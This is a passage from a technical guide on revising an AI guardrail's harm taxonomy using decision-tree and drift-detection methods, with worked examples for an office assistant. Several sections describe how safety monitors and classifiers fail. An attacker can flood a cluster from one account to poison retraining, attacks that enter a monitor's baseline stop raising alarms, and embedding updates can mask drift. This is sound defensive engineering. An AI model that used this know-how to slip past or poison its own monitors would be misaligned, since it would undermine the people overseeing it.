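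The proof behind reduced-error pruning doesn't apply to written rules, because it requires that changing one branch doesn't affect the others. When all the definitions are in one prompt, deleting one can change how the model interprets the rest, so the team has to rerun all the held-out cases, not just those in the edited category. The team should also run the unedited guardrail twice to measure how many verdicts change without an edit.

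When two rules overlap, each can look redundant because the other catches the same cases. Suppose one rule blocks files sent to private addresses and another blocks customer lists sent outside the company. Both catch a customer list sent to a private address. If such lists are the only held-out cases that either rule catches, removing either rule alone adds no errors, but removing both lets the lists through. The team should therefore remove one rule at a time and retest before considering the next.

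The penalty for complexity should depend on how many separate distinctions the guardrail has to make. Word count is a poor measure of the remaining categories' complexity. "Block anything suspicious" is shorter than a rule about payroll files, but reviewers and models will apply it less consistently. This count of distinctions is less precise than the description length that Mehta and colleagues calculate, which has an exact value for each threshold in a tree.

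### Stop early or prune afterwards

The evidence tests for splitting are a way of stopping early, because they keep weak categories from forming. This saves work and keeps untested rules away from real requests. Esposito and colleagues give two reasons why stopping early can go wrong. The first is that a minimum number of cases rules out genuine exceptions, and so does a significance test, because small categories rarely pass one. The second is that testing distinctions one at a time can miss two that are useful only together.

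Suppose a leaf in the office assistant's tree covers payroll files and invoices, which go either to the firm that runs the payroll or to a customer:

| | To the payroll firm | To a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | 30 to allow | 30 to block |
| Invoice | 30 to block | 30 to allow |

Splitting the cases by file type produces two groups, each with half its cases to block and half to allow, so the information gain is zero. Splitting by recipient also gains nothing. Using both splits separates the cases perfectly and gains one full bit. If every split had to show a gain on its own, both would be rejected, however much data was available. Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their penalty. A split whose benefit is smaller than the penalty can still belong in the best tree, provided that a further split below it has a large enough benefit.

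Growing the tree before pruning it can find such pairs, but it also produces many more false categories. Ten distinctions make 45 pairs, each of which might fit noise, and the pruning methods above don't reliably remove the false categories that result.

A guardrail can use both approaches if the growing tree doesn't affect live verdicts. The program can try out deeper splits as notes on stored cases, and add a whole subtree to the guardrail only after it survives pruning on later cases, with a correction for the number of subtrees tried. The strict tests for splitting still apply to categories already in force.

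When cases keep arriving, pruning has to be repeated rather than done once at the end. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2025) describes tree learners for data streams that prune the affected parent nodes instead of replacing the whole tree. A guardrail team can prune its taxonomy this way on a schedule, for example by reviewing old leaves every quarter when it checks for new splits. A person should decide whether to remove a leaf that has had few cases since the last review, because an attack that has stopped and one that is rare can look the same over three months.

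## Tell a lasting change in the threats from noise

A category can fit all past cases and still go out of date, because the requests that reach a guardrail change over time. Assis and colleagues divide concept drift into real drift, in which the right verdict on a given request changes, and virtual drift, in which only the mix of requests changes. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use "concept drift" mainly for real drift.

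### Four changes that need different responses

A guardrail team needs a finer division, because different changes call for different revisions.

| Change | Example for the office assistant | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| More of a known harm | Thefts through sharing links triple | Staffing and alerts, but not the categories |
| A known harm in a new form | The same thefts arrive in Portuguese | Training examples or wording, in the same category |
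| A new harm | The assistant gains a payments tool, and someone tries to redirect a supplier's payment | A new leaf |
| A changed policy | The company stops sharing customer lists with resellers | The rule, and the labels of old cases |

A policy change is real drift. The other changes are mainly virtual drift, although the company may also have to decide for the first time what it forbids when a new harm appears.

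The overall error rate can't distinguish a change in the mix of threats from a guardrail that has got worse. Suppose the guardrail misses 5% of thefts by e-mail and 20% of thefts by sharing link. If sharing links go from a third of all thefts to two thirds, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, even though the guardrail is no worse at catching either kind.

A better check starts with a random sample of recent requests, which reviewers sort into the existing leaves. If a leaf has more cases but the same error rate, the team is seeing more of a known harm. If the error rate within a leaf has risen, the harm has probably taken a new form. Cases that fit only in "other" may be a new harm. The reviewers should also relabel some old cases without seeing the earlier verdicts. If their answers have changed, either the policy or their reading of it has changed. The company already knows the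 date of any official policy change, but changes in how reviewers read the policy are not announced.

The speed of a change and whether it recurs also matter. A sudden change, such as the launch of a new tool, can make old cases irrelevant immediately. A gradual change leaves old and new patterns mixed for months, so discarding old cases too early loses useful evidence. A recurring change, such as a burst of invoice fraud at the end of each quarter, looks like a new threat compared with last month but normal compared with the same weeks last year.

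### Detect a change in an average

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a program that tracks the average of a stream of numbers. For a guardrail, each number could be 1 if a reviewer finds the verdict wrong and 0 if it is right. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values that grows while the average looks steady, so the team doesn't have to guess how fast threats change.

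As values arrive, ADWIN tries different ways of dividing the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

With 1,000 cases in each part and δ = 0.05, m is 500 and ε is 0.109. The error rate therefore has to rise by about 11 percentage points before ADWIN reacts. A second version uses the variance σ² of the values in the window:

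ε = √(2σ² ln(2n/δ) / m) + 2 ln(2n/δ) / (3m).

When errors average 5% over the whole window, this threshold is about 6 points, so a rise from roughly 2% to 8% would trigger it. A rise that starts from 5% has to reach about 7.5 points, because the extra errors also increase the variance. (A later paper by the same researchers prints m twice as large, which would lower the basic threshold from 11 points to about 8.)

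Bifet and Gavaldà prove two guarantees for the basic version. If the average hasn't changed, the chance that ADWIN drops old values at any one step is at most δ. If the true averages differ by more than 2ε, which is 22 points here, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit on false alarms applies to each step separately, so a stream with thousands of steps needs a smaller δ. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises the threshold only from 11 points to 13.5.

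The formula suits an error rate, which is an average, but it needs many independent cases. At five reviewed cases a week, the office assistant's leaf would take almost eight years to reach 2,000.

The backup split's rules were wrong on 30 of the original 120 cases and on 60 of the next 120, a rise of 25 points. ADWIN would not flag this rise, because its threshold for two windows of 120 is 29 points. An ordinary comparison of the two batches, planned in advance and done once, puts the rise at four standard errors. Counting the attacker's campaign as a single case reduces the rise to 17 points, or about 2.5 standard errors, which still deserves a closer look. ADWIN is less sensitive because it guards against false alarms at every step and every division of the window. For a single leaf, a planned quarterly comparison is a better choice than ADWIN, which suits the guardrail's total traffic.

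### Watch for changes between reviews

Labels rarely arrive in real time, so a classifier can get much worse without producing any error signal (Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*). Leong tested a monitor that needs no labels and instead compares the distribution of a guardrail's recent scores with a fixed earlier sample. In 800 test runs with a constructed change, the monitor raised a correct alarm and raised none on matching unchanged traffic 86.8% of the time. On mixed production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative requests. The changed text in the test runs was mostly harmful and the earlier sample harmless, so an alarm showed that the scores had moved, but not necessarily that the guardrail had become less accurate.

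Counting blocked requests misses harm that slips past a guardrail, because that harm arrives as allowed traffic and leaves the count unchanged (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026, *Regime-Conditional Verification*). Sandoval and Topcu's monitor uses the internal state of Llama Guard 3 to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong. It raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts stay more common than usual.

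To test the monitor, researchers mixed ten unfamiliar harm categories into recorded traffic, one at a time, and slowly raised each category's share from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By that point, about 420 requests from the new category would have arrived. The monitor also gave 14 false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic.

Each alarm led to an audit in which reviewers labelled up to four batches of 300 cases. The researchers used the labels to update the monitor's estimates, which also correct the guardrail's verdicts. They accepted an update if the share of harm caught and the false-block rate were both within 5 points of their earlier levels. An update passed in 79 of 100 episodes, but it caught more harm than the old version in only 44 of those 79. With 300 test cases, the measured share of harm caught had a standard error of 3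 to 7 points, so some updates may have passed by luck.

A monitor can also stop detecting attacks once they become part of its baseline for normal traffic. In a further test, Sandoval and Topcu added each new harm to that baseline after a successful repair, and two later campaigns raised no alarm. A team can guard against this by also comparing current traffic with a clean sample that it never updates automatically.

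Some apparent drift comes from updates to the team's own software. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that safety classifiers built on embeddings can fail when a model update shifts the embeddings by only 1–2%. If a drift monitor uses embeddings, such an update can look like a new threat, so the team should re-embed its stored examples and recompute its thresholds whenever the embedding model changes.

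### Grow a replacement before removing the old branch

Tree learners can respond to a suspected change by testing a replacement branch before adopting it. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, describe an earlier program called CVFDT, which checks every 10,000 cases whether each split is still the best available. If a split isn't, CVFDT grows a replacement branch from the next 9,000 cases while the old branch keeps making predictions. It then compares the two branches on the following 1,000 cases and switches only if the replacement is more accurate.

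Bifet and Gavaldà replaced these fixed periods with ADWIN detectors throughout the tree, so a replacement starts growing as soon as a detector finds a change. In one test, they reversed every right answer at regular intervals. With 100,000 cases between reversals, their best version was wrong 14% of the time, compared with 29% for the best CVFDT setting. With only 1,000 cases between reversals, their best version was still wrong 35% of the time, so even a good detector can't help much when threats change faster than evidence accumulates.

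For a guardrail, the replacement would be a redrafted leaf that judges the same requests as the old one without affecting what the agent does. A false alarm then uses some computing and review time but changes no verdicts. The comparison between the two leaves is fair only if reviewers label a random sample of requests, including those the old leaf blocked. The redrafted leaf must still pass the tests required of any revision before a staged release.

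### How Sangfor's guardrail finds and learns new threats

Sangfor's retraining system, which Ming and colleagues call SESG, is one of the few with published results from production. Staff look for new jailbreak techniques (ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety training) in customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and security forums. For new kinds of harm, SESG also searches live traffic:

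1. It turns each conversation into an embedding and finds the ten most similar training examples. The novelty score is the average of 1 minus the similarity to each of them.
2. It keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training examples' own scores, with each example compared to the rest.
3. It clusters these conversations and sends a cluster to staff once it has at least 30 members.
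4. Staff decide whether the cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise.

The percentile sets how much material reaches the clustering step. Even if live traffic still resembled the training data, about 1% of it would pass the cut, or 1,000 conversations out of every 100,000. Separating drift from noise therefore depends mainly on clustering and human judgement. A fixed minimum of 30 cases per cluster also becomes easier to reach as traffic grows. Thirty cases are weak evidence about an error rate, but here they only determine whether a person reviews the cluster.

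Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harm, the harmless examples all concern the same topic as the harmful ones. For example, requests for help with gambling appear alongside requests for material that discourages it, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking every mention of gambling. The current guardrail then classifies each example eight times. SESG keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is uncertain about, and only some of the rest.

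SESG trains each new guardrail from the original base model on all the examples kept so far, instead of continuing to train the current guardrail, so the team can discard a bad round completely. The new version goes live if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If the score on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new examples. In all other cases, it runs a second stage of training focused on the remaining errors. After two failures, a person takes over.

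Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

A team copying the deployment rule should add a limit on false blocks. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a guardrail that caught all the harm could block 10% of the harmless requests and still have an F1 score of 95. Uber's limit for its customer-facing guardrail is 1%.

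Ming and colleagues compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which learns only when a detector finds an unusual request. The detector measures how far each request lies from the centres of the known safe and unsafe examples. In its developers' own tests, it found 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, and 96.8% of its detections were right.

AdaptiveGuard did much worse on new harms in ordinary language. Its F1 score was 18.80 on misinformation about which country a territory belongs to and 70.05 on misinformation that could lead to physical harm. Its detector never fired on either, so AdaptiveGuard never learned them. SESG scored 98.98 and 99.21 in the rounds that addressed these harms. Ming and colleagues had an interest in the result, but the explanation is convincing because the form of these requests was not unusual.

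SESG's novelty score measures differences in meaning, which should help with such cases. But Ming and colleagues say such gaps come to light mainly through customers. The 14 closed scenarios are therefore better evidence that SESG can learn a confirmed threat than that it can find one on its own.

### Small losses can add up

SESG's deployment rule compares each version only with the one just before it, so small permitted losses could add up to a large one. The first round raised the F1 score on harmful requests in classical Chinese from 72.68 to 96.65. The rule would have allowed a loss of 5 points in each of the next five rounds, which would have brought the score down to 71.65, below where it started.

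That didn't happen. The F1 scores for this threat after each round were:

| Test set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production requests | 96.65 | 96.11 | 95.56 | 95.23 | 96.41 | 96.24 |
| Independent examples | 93.96 | 91.66 | 97.33 | 94.63 | 93.05 | 94.03 |

The production score fell 1.42 points over three rounds and then mostly recovered. The score for each production threat that SESG had already learned never fell more than 0.83 points in a single round. The score on the independent examples varied more, falling 4.28 points between the third and fifth rounds. On one general safety benchmark, the score fell 4 points in the fourth round and regained most of that in the fifth.

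Training on all the earlier examples probably explains why the losses stayed small. But six rounds are a short history for a system that closed 14 scenarios in two months. A safer rule would also limit the total loss since a threat's first successful release, which would catch a slow decline without extra measurements.

### When a guardrail learns from its own verdicts

Suppose the office assistant's guardrail blocks every file sent to a private address. Some of those files may be going to employees who work from home, but because the files never arrive, nobody finds out that sending them would have been harmless. If the team counts each block as a confirmed theft, it is using the guardrail's past decisions as evidence for future ones.

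Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis, notes that medical researchers have long known a closely related problem as verification bias. This bias arises when only patients selected for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis, and it can make an earlier test look more or less accurate than it is.

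*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even if nothing in the world changes. In a guardrail version of the paper's example, every request is legitimate, but the guardrail blocks one type that makes up 90% of them. The retraining data therefore contains only good outcomes from the other 10%. In the paper's simple model, a single number moves the two types' scores in opposite directions, so each good outcome for the allowed type makes the blocked type look worse, and retraining makes the guardrail more confident in its mistake. A real guardrail is more flexible, but it still gets no evidence that would correct the error.

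Retraining a guardrail on its own verdicts can work when threats change slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected ten months of harmless prompts and jailbreaks from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained it weekly, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the period, the same as with human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8% at the same false-block rate.

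The method depended on good initial training. With only one week of human-labelled data and a false-block rate of 1%, the self-trained detector caught 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for no retraining and 99.8% for retraining on human labels. This comparison was run only once, so the half-point loss relative to no retraining may be chance, but the 2.3-point gap to retraining on human labels is too large to ignore.

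The detector also failed when attacks changed suddenly. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack that were missing from the training data, and the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt can make a model answer harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. The main result may also be optimistic, because the study simulated most of the jailbreak traffic from the changing popularity of 76 published prompts and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it.

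An outside check can reveal some mistakes. Broadhurst and colleagues run a general-purpose guardrail beside their own rules and look for conversations that only the general one flags. They found eight such conversations among 100 unlabelled ones. But as Ming and colleagues object, the comparison misses harm that neither guardrail flags, and it doesn't look for legitimate requests that the rules block by mistake.

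Random review covers both kinds of error. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses a gate that decides which of an AI system's proposed actions to carry out. If the gate lets an action through with a known probability p, weighting its outcome by 1/p corrects for the missing outcomes of blocked actions. This fails when a fixed rule always blocks certain requests, because p is then zero.

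A guardrail team can avoid that problem without letting dangerous requests through, since a person can review a blocked request without carrying it out. Suppose the guardrail blocks 1,000 requests in a month and reviewers check a random 50, so that each checked request represents 20. If four are legitimate, the estimate is 80 wrongly blocked requests, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 190. The team should sample allowed requests in the same way. Reviewers may need to ask the sender when the text alone doesn't settle a question, such as whether a private address belongs to an employee.

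### When one source supplies most of the evidence

A cluster can also look like a trend because one person, or one faulty script, produced most of it. SESG's minimum of 30 counts conversations, not separate people. Someone trying to mislead the guardrail could exploit this to make an isolated pattern look widespread. The problem matters more for a new cluster than when testing a split, because a new cluster may have no earlier cases to compare it with.

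Limiting how much each source can contribute is a simple defence. Suppose 24 of the 30 requests in a cluster come from one account and the other six each come from a different account. If each account can contribute at most three requests, the cluster counts as nine and doesn't reach the minimum. The team should keep the extra requests on file, and it can still block the account immediately, because that takes less evidence than adding a permanent category.

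Such limits, like grouping cases before a split, do little against someone who controls many accounts. A team can make this manipulation harder by requiring a pattern to last several weeks or appear at more than one customer before it changes the taxonomy. These requirements also delay the response to a real new harm that begins with a single insider, so staff need to be able to override them in severe cases.

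Live traffic should never go directly into the training data or the monitor's baseline of normal use. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation in SESG because it makes the system hard to poison. That step won't work if the reviewer sees only 30 convincing examples, so the review screen should also show how many separate sources the cluster has and how much of it came from the largest one.

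## Revise the tree without rearranging all of it

Once staff confirm a new threat, the team can add a leaf for it or rebuild the whole taxonomy from old and new cases. A rebuild uses all the evidence, but it can move many cases between categories for reasons unrelated to the threat. Several methods from tree learning limit these unrelated moves.

### Why a few cases can change a whole branch

Most tree learners are greedy. They choose the best split for all the cases, divide the cases by it, and repeat this within each group without revising earlier splits. The top split therefore determines which cases every later choice can use. If two candidates for the top split are nearly tied, a few cases can change which one the program chooses, and it then builds the rest of the tree from differently grouped cases.

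Channel and recipient nearly tie in the office assistant's leaf, with gains only 0.005 bits apart. Suppose the 120 cases fall into these groups:

| | Known recipient | Unknown recipient |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 40 (6 to block) | 20 (12 to block) |
| Sharing link | 20 (9 to block) | 20 (15 to block) |
| Code repository | 5 (4 to block) | 15 (14 to block) |

Deleting any one of 26 of the 120 cases would put recipient ahead. If the team drew 120 cases at random from this set, allowing repeats, recipient would win a little under half the time.

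If the tree stops after one split, splitting by recipient instead of channel reverses the verdict on 45 cases: the 20 e-mails to unknown recipients and the 25 files that reach known recipients by link or repository. If the tree uses both distinctions, swapping their order changes no verdicts, because each of the six groups keeps its own majority verdict. The swap still changes the upper categories and their monthly totals.

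In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured how often changes to the training data replace a tree's best split. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, and their method updates those trees when someone adds or deletes training data. Changing a single case usually left the best split in place, but changing between 0.1% and 1% of the data usually made the second-best split the best.

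That result may overstate the disruption, because their program considers up to 1,024 thresholds for each numerical attribute. The new split could use the same attribute with a slightly different threshold, whereas channel and recipient are different attributes.

Lin and colleagues also give an approximate safety margin. When a random share λ of the data is deleted, a split should stay ahead as long as its gain is more than 1/(1 − λ) times the runner-up's. Channel's gain is about 3% higher than recipient's, so channel should stay ahead after the loss of three cases. But the rule describes an average deletion, and in an unlucky one, losing a single case can reverse the order.

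Their remedy is to keep the current split as long as it ranks in roughly the top tenth of the candidates, and to rebuild the branch below it only when the split falls out of that group. After they added 0.1% more data, the updated models agreed with fully retrained ones on 94.7% to 99.6% of test cases, depending on the dataset. A guardrail with ten candidate distinctions can't use this rule as it stands, since the top tenth would contain only the leader. It could instead keep the current split unless another beats it by a fixed margin, such as 0.05 bits.

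### Split early and reconsider later

A plain Hoeffding tree never changes a split once it is made. After a node splits, it only passes cases down to the leaves below. This keeps the upper categories fixed, but it also makes early mistakes permanent, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the size of the tree.

The Extremely Fast Decision Tree, the eager tree Manapragada and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps counting cases at nodes that have already split. In their experiments, it checked leaves every 200 cases and existing splits every 2,000. If another distinction beats the current one by more than the Hoeffding margin, the program replaces the split. If not splitting would be better, it turns the node back into a leaf.

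They prove that if the distribution of the data doesn't change, this tree converges to the one an ordinary learner would build from unlimited cases. As cases accumulate, the measured gains approach their true values and the margin shrinks towards zero, so the best split is eventually placed at the top of the tree and stays there. Each branch then receives the same mix of cases as in the ideal tree, and the same argument applies to the next level. The proof assumes that no two distinctions have exactly the same gain. It relies on the margin shrinking to zero, but not on the Hoeffding bound being valid for information gain.

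A tree that eventually converges may still be rearranged many times first, and each rearrangement can create a lot of work. Replacing a split discards the whole branch below it, along with its counts. In a guardrail, the branch would also contain written rules, exemptions and the results of reviewer-agreement tests. A team that stores its cases can re-sort them under the new split immediately, but it would have to write and test the rules again.

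The margin does prevent the program from switching on a near tie. When a reviewer changed one verdict in the office assistant's leaf, recipient moved ahead of channel by 0.011 bits. With 120 cases and a 5% risk of error, the margin is 0.11 bits, so the program would keep channel, whereas a full rebuild would switch to recipient.

But the same margin also favors whichever distinction the leaf split on first. If recipient had been ahead at that point, replacing it with channel, which leads by 0.005 bits, would take about 60,000 cases, or 230 years at five cases a week. The order of the early cases would in effect have settled the choice permanently.

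The order of cases also matters because new leaves start counting from zero, so cases that arrive before a split help to choose it but don't affect the counts below it. *Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees* (Manapragada, Webb and colleagues, 2020) found that this reset helps the tree adapt to sudden changes, although the designers of the original algorithm adopted it for convenience.

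In the 2018 experiments, Manapragada and colleagues ran each dataset in its original order and in ten shuffled versions. One dataset contained images of characters in 153 fonts, sorted alphabetically by font. In that order, the Extremely Fast Decision Tree reached about 99.8% accuracy because it quickly dropped splits that had suited earlier fonts. But the test revealed the right answer after each prediction, so a program that repeated the last answer would also have done very well. The score doesn't show that the final tree could recognise all 153 fonts. Reports to a guardrail often arrive in similar runs, as one campaign follows another, so a team should also test the finished taxonomy on cases from every period.

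### Charge for each changed node

Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, include the cost of rearrangement directly in the choice of tree. They had in mind models that a person must check before use, such as one that decides which patients get treatment first. Their algorithm, Keep-Regrow, looks for the tree with the lowest value of

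loss = errors + α × nodes + β × changed nodes.

Errors are counted on all the cases collected so far. Nodes include both questions and leaves. If the program changes the question at a node, that node and everything below it count as changed. (The printed equations apply the charge to unchanged nodes instead, but the text and the worked example make the intended rule clear.)

The algorithm starts at the top and compares two options at each node:

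1. Keep the question, then make the same comparison in each branch below it.
2. Regrow the branch from scratch with an ordinary tree learner, prune it, and count every node in it as changed.

It takes the option with the lower loss. This is much faster than trying every possible tree, but it can miss a better tree because it tries only one alternative at each node, the regrown branch.

Simmons and colleagues recommend a penalty of α = 5 for each extra node and β = 1 for each changed node. Splitting a leaf in two replaces one node with three. The penalty is 10 for the two extra nodes plus 3 for the three changed nodes, so the split has to remove more than 13 errors. Replacing a whole 15-node tree, from the top question down, with another of the same size changes all 15 nodes, so it has to remove more than 15 errors.

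Suppose the office assistant's current tree asks only whether a file goes by e-mail, allowing e-mails and blocking the rest. It has three alternatives:

| Option | Errors | Nodes | Changed nodes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the e-mail question | 36 | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| Ask about the recipient instead | 33 | 3 | 3 | 51 |
| Keep it and divide e-mails by recipient | 32 | 5 | 3 | 60 |

The first two options tie, so a single changed verdict could decide between them. A larger β would prevent this, and the team can estimate how large it needs to be. The e-mail and recipient questions lead to different verdicts on 45 cases. If neither question were really better, the difference between their error counts would have a standard deviation of √45, or about 6.7. A lead of two standard deviations is about 13 errors, and requiring it for three changed nodes corresponds to β = 4.5.

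A fixed β also gives less protection as the data grows. Thirteen errors are 1.3% of 1,000 cases but only 0.13% of 10,000, and chance differences grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases. To keep the same protection, a team would need to raise β roughly in proportion to that square root.

Simmons and colleagues tested Keep-Regrow on six public datasets, three from particle physics and one each on skin colour, poker hands and forest cover. They gave it up to ten batches of 1,000 cases and repeated each test 12 times. They measured accuracy on 100,000 further cases, enough to estimate each run's accuracy to within about 0.3 percentage points.

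With β = 1, the updated trees were more similar to their predecessors than fully retrained trees were, and lost only a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy. Even with β = 0, the updated trees were usually more similar to their predecessors than retrained trees were, with no loss of accuracy, because the algorithm keeps any branch that regrowing wouldn't improve. With β = 100, the tree never changed, so it learned nothing from new batches.

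The Extremely Fast Decision Tree did worse in this comparison. It was less accurate after 10,000 cases than Keep-Regrow was after 1,000, and when the question at the top changed, its similarity to the previous version sometimes fell close to zero. Simmons and colleagues add that it can reorder questions to put the most informative one first without improving accuracy. The test was somewhat unfair, since its designers built the tree for speed and for streams of hundreds of thousands of cases or more.

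Keep-Regrow suits the size of a guardrail's data better, and it requires storing old cases, which a guardrail team can do. But Simmons and colleagues didn't measure how long people took to check the trees, so the number of changed nodes may not reflect the work of reviewing them. For written categories, the team would also have to decide what counts as a change. Correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't count as a change, but replacing "customers" with "external partners" should count as a new node.

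### Limit the edits in each revision

A simpler safeguard is to cap the number of edits. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge, 2025) studies how much a tree can improve if a program may change at most k of its questions. The paper proves that finding the best k changes is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

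Even a small taxonomy has many possible combinations of edits. With 20 leaves and ten possible distinctions in each, there are 200 single edits, 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. If a language model has to reclassify the guardrail's test cases after every edit, it is practical to test all the single edits and perhaps a few promising pairs.

Trying only single edits may not reduce accuracy much. When Harviainen and colleagues started from trees built by standard methods, one well-chosen edit usually removed only a few errors, which suggests that those trees were already close to the best among similar trees. But they measured this on the data used to build the trees, so the result is weak evidence of how many edits a taxonomy needs after the threats change.

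Replacing channel with recipient is a single edit, but it gives all 120 cases a new category, so a team should limit the share of cases that move as well as the number of edits. For example, it might allow three edits a month and require a person's approval if more than 5% of held-out cases change category. Those figures are a starting point and don't come from research.

Small changes can also add up. If a random 5% of cases moved every month, 46% would have moved at least once within a year. The team should therefore compare each revision with the one from a year earlier as well as with the previous one. It can also rebuild the taxonomy offline once a year to see how much the limits reduce accuracy.

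### Measure how much a rebuild changes

To measure instability, a team can build the taxonomy several times and sort the same held-out cases with each version. Three kinds of rebuild separate the possible causes:

1. The same cases in the same order show how much the language model varies by itself.
2. The same cases in shuffled order add the effect of order.
3. Random samples of the cases add the effect of which cases happened to arrive.

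Random sampling should draw whole campaigns rather than individual messages. If the team draws as many campaigns as it has, allowing repeats, each campaign has about a 37% chance of being left out. A leaf that depends on a single campaign would disappear from more than a third of the rebuilds, so leaves that people added for severe harms should stay fixed.

Ten rebuilds give 45 pairs to compare, but the pairs are not independent, because each rebuild appears in nine of them. The team can estimate the uncertainty in the average by leaving out one rebuild at a time and recalculating, as Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) do in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*.

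When the office assistant's leaf changes from channel to recipient, 45 of 120 verdicts change, a churn of 37.5%, although accuracy stays almost the same.

Measuring category churn takes one more step, because a rebuild may give an old category a new name. The team first pairs old and new categories so that as many cases as possible stay in matching ones. Here, "e-mail" pairs with "known recipient" and "sharing link" with "unknown recipient", which leaves 40 + 20 = 60 cases in matching categories. The other 60 have moved, so category churn is 50%.

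The adjusted Rand index avoids pairing categories by looking at pairs of cases. It compares how many pairs share a category in both versions with how many would do so by chance:

adjusted Rand index = (S − E) / (M − E).

S is the number of pairs that share a category in both versions. Out of N pairs in total, A share a category in the old version and B share one in the new version. E = AB/N is the value of S expected by chance, and M = (A + B)/2. An index of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

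The 120 cases form 7,140 pairs. Of these, 2,740 share a channel, 3,565 share a recipient type and 1,465 share both. E is therefore 1,368, M is 3,152.5, and the index is 97/1,784, or 0.05, which means the new grouping matches the old one only slightly better than chance.

A useful split also lowers the index. Suppose the team keeps the channels and divides only the e-mail leaf into customers, suppliers and private addresses:

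| Revision | Verdict churn | Category churn | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace channel with recipient | 37.5% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Divide the e-mail leaf in three | 11.7% | 25% | 0.64 |

The index is only 0.64 in the second row, even though adding up the three new leaves gives the old e-mail total. The team should therefore also calculate the index one level up, where it would be 1 for the divided leaf and still 0.05 for the change to recipient.

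Churn and the Rand index depend only on where cases end up, so they miss changes to rules that no test case reaches. Bertsimas and Digalakis compare the trees themselves. They describe each leaf by its path, which consists of the values each attribute may take and the final verdict. The distance between two paths is the share of values on which they differ, summed over the attributes, plus a penalty λ if the verdicts differ. A program then pairs the paths of the two trees to minimize the total distance, and adds a penalty for any path left over.

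For example, the "e-mail" path allows one of three channels and either type of recipient, while "known recipient" allows all three channels and one type. They differ on 2/3 of the channels and 1/2 of the recipient types, for a distance of 1.17. Pairing "sharing link" with "unknown recipient" adds another 1.17, and the leftover code-repository path adds 1/3, for a total of 2.67. For trees with at most D levels of yes-or-no questions, the distance can't exceed 2^D × (2D + λ). With D = 2 and λ = 4, that limit is 32, so the distance between these two trees is 8% of the limit.

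Even two trees with no question in common can be a small percentage of the maximum distance apart, because the maximum is far larger than realistic trees reach. In one of Bertsimas and Digalakis's examples, an ordinary tree for predicting whether a tumour would return went from four levels to two, and from five attributes to two, when the amount of data doubled, a distance of 11.21%. A tree built with their stabilising method kept the same questions and shifted one threshold slightly, a distance of only 0.18%.

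Their distance measure needs a fixed list of attributes with known values, which a taxonomy written in English doesn't have. A team can use it if every leaf has structured conditions, such as channel and recipient. Otherwise the team should rely on churn and the Rand index, and have a person read the changes in wording.

### How much taxonomies written by language models vary

Bagal and colleagues asked eight leading models to find the main themes in the same customer-support feedback, ten times for each question. They defined theme churn between two answers as 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in each answer and M is the number of themes that match. With 100 records, average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If both answers list five themes, a churn of 0.62 means about two match.

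Keeping a stored taxonomy greatly reduced churn. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn was 0.765 when the model grouped the records from scratch and 0.104 when it answered from stored themes that already had records assigned to them. Splitting the work among ten model calls and combining the results didn't help, as churn was 0.841. Careful instructions didn't help much either. The best of three prompts asked for standard labels and stable boundaries, and churn without a stored taxonomy still averaged about 0.80.

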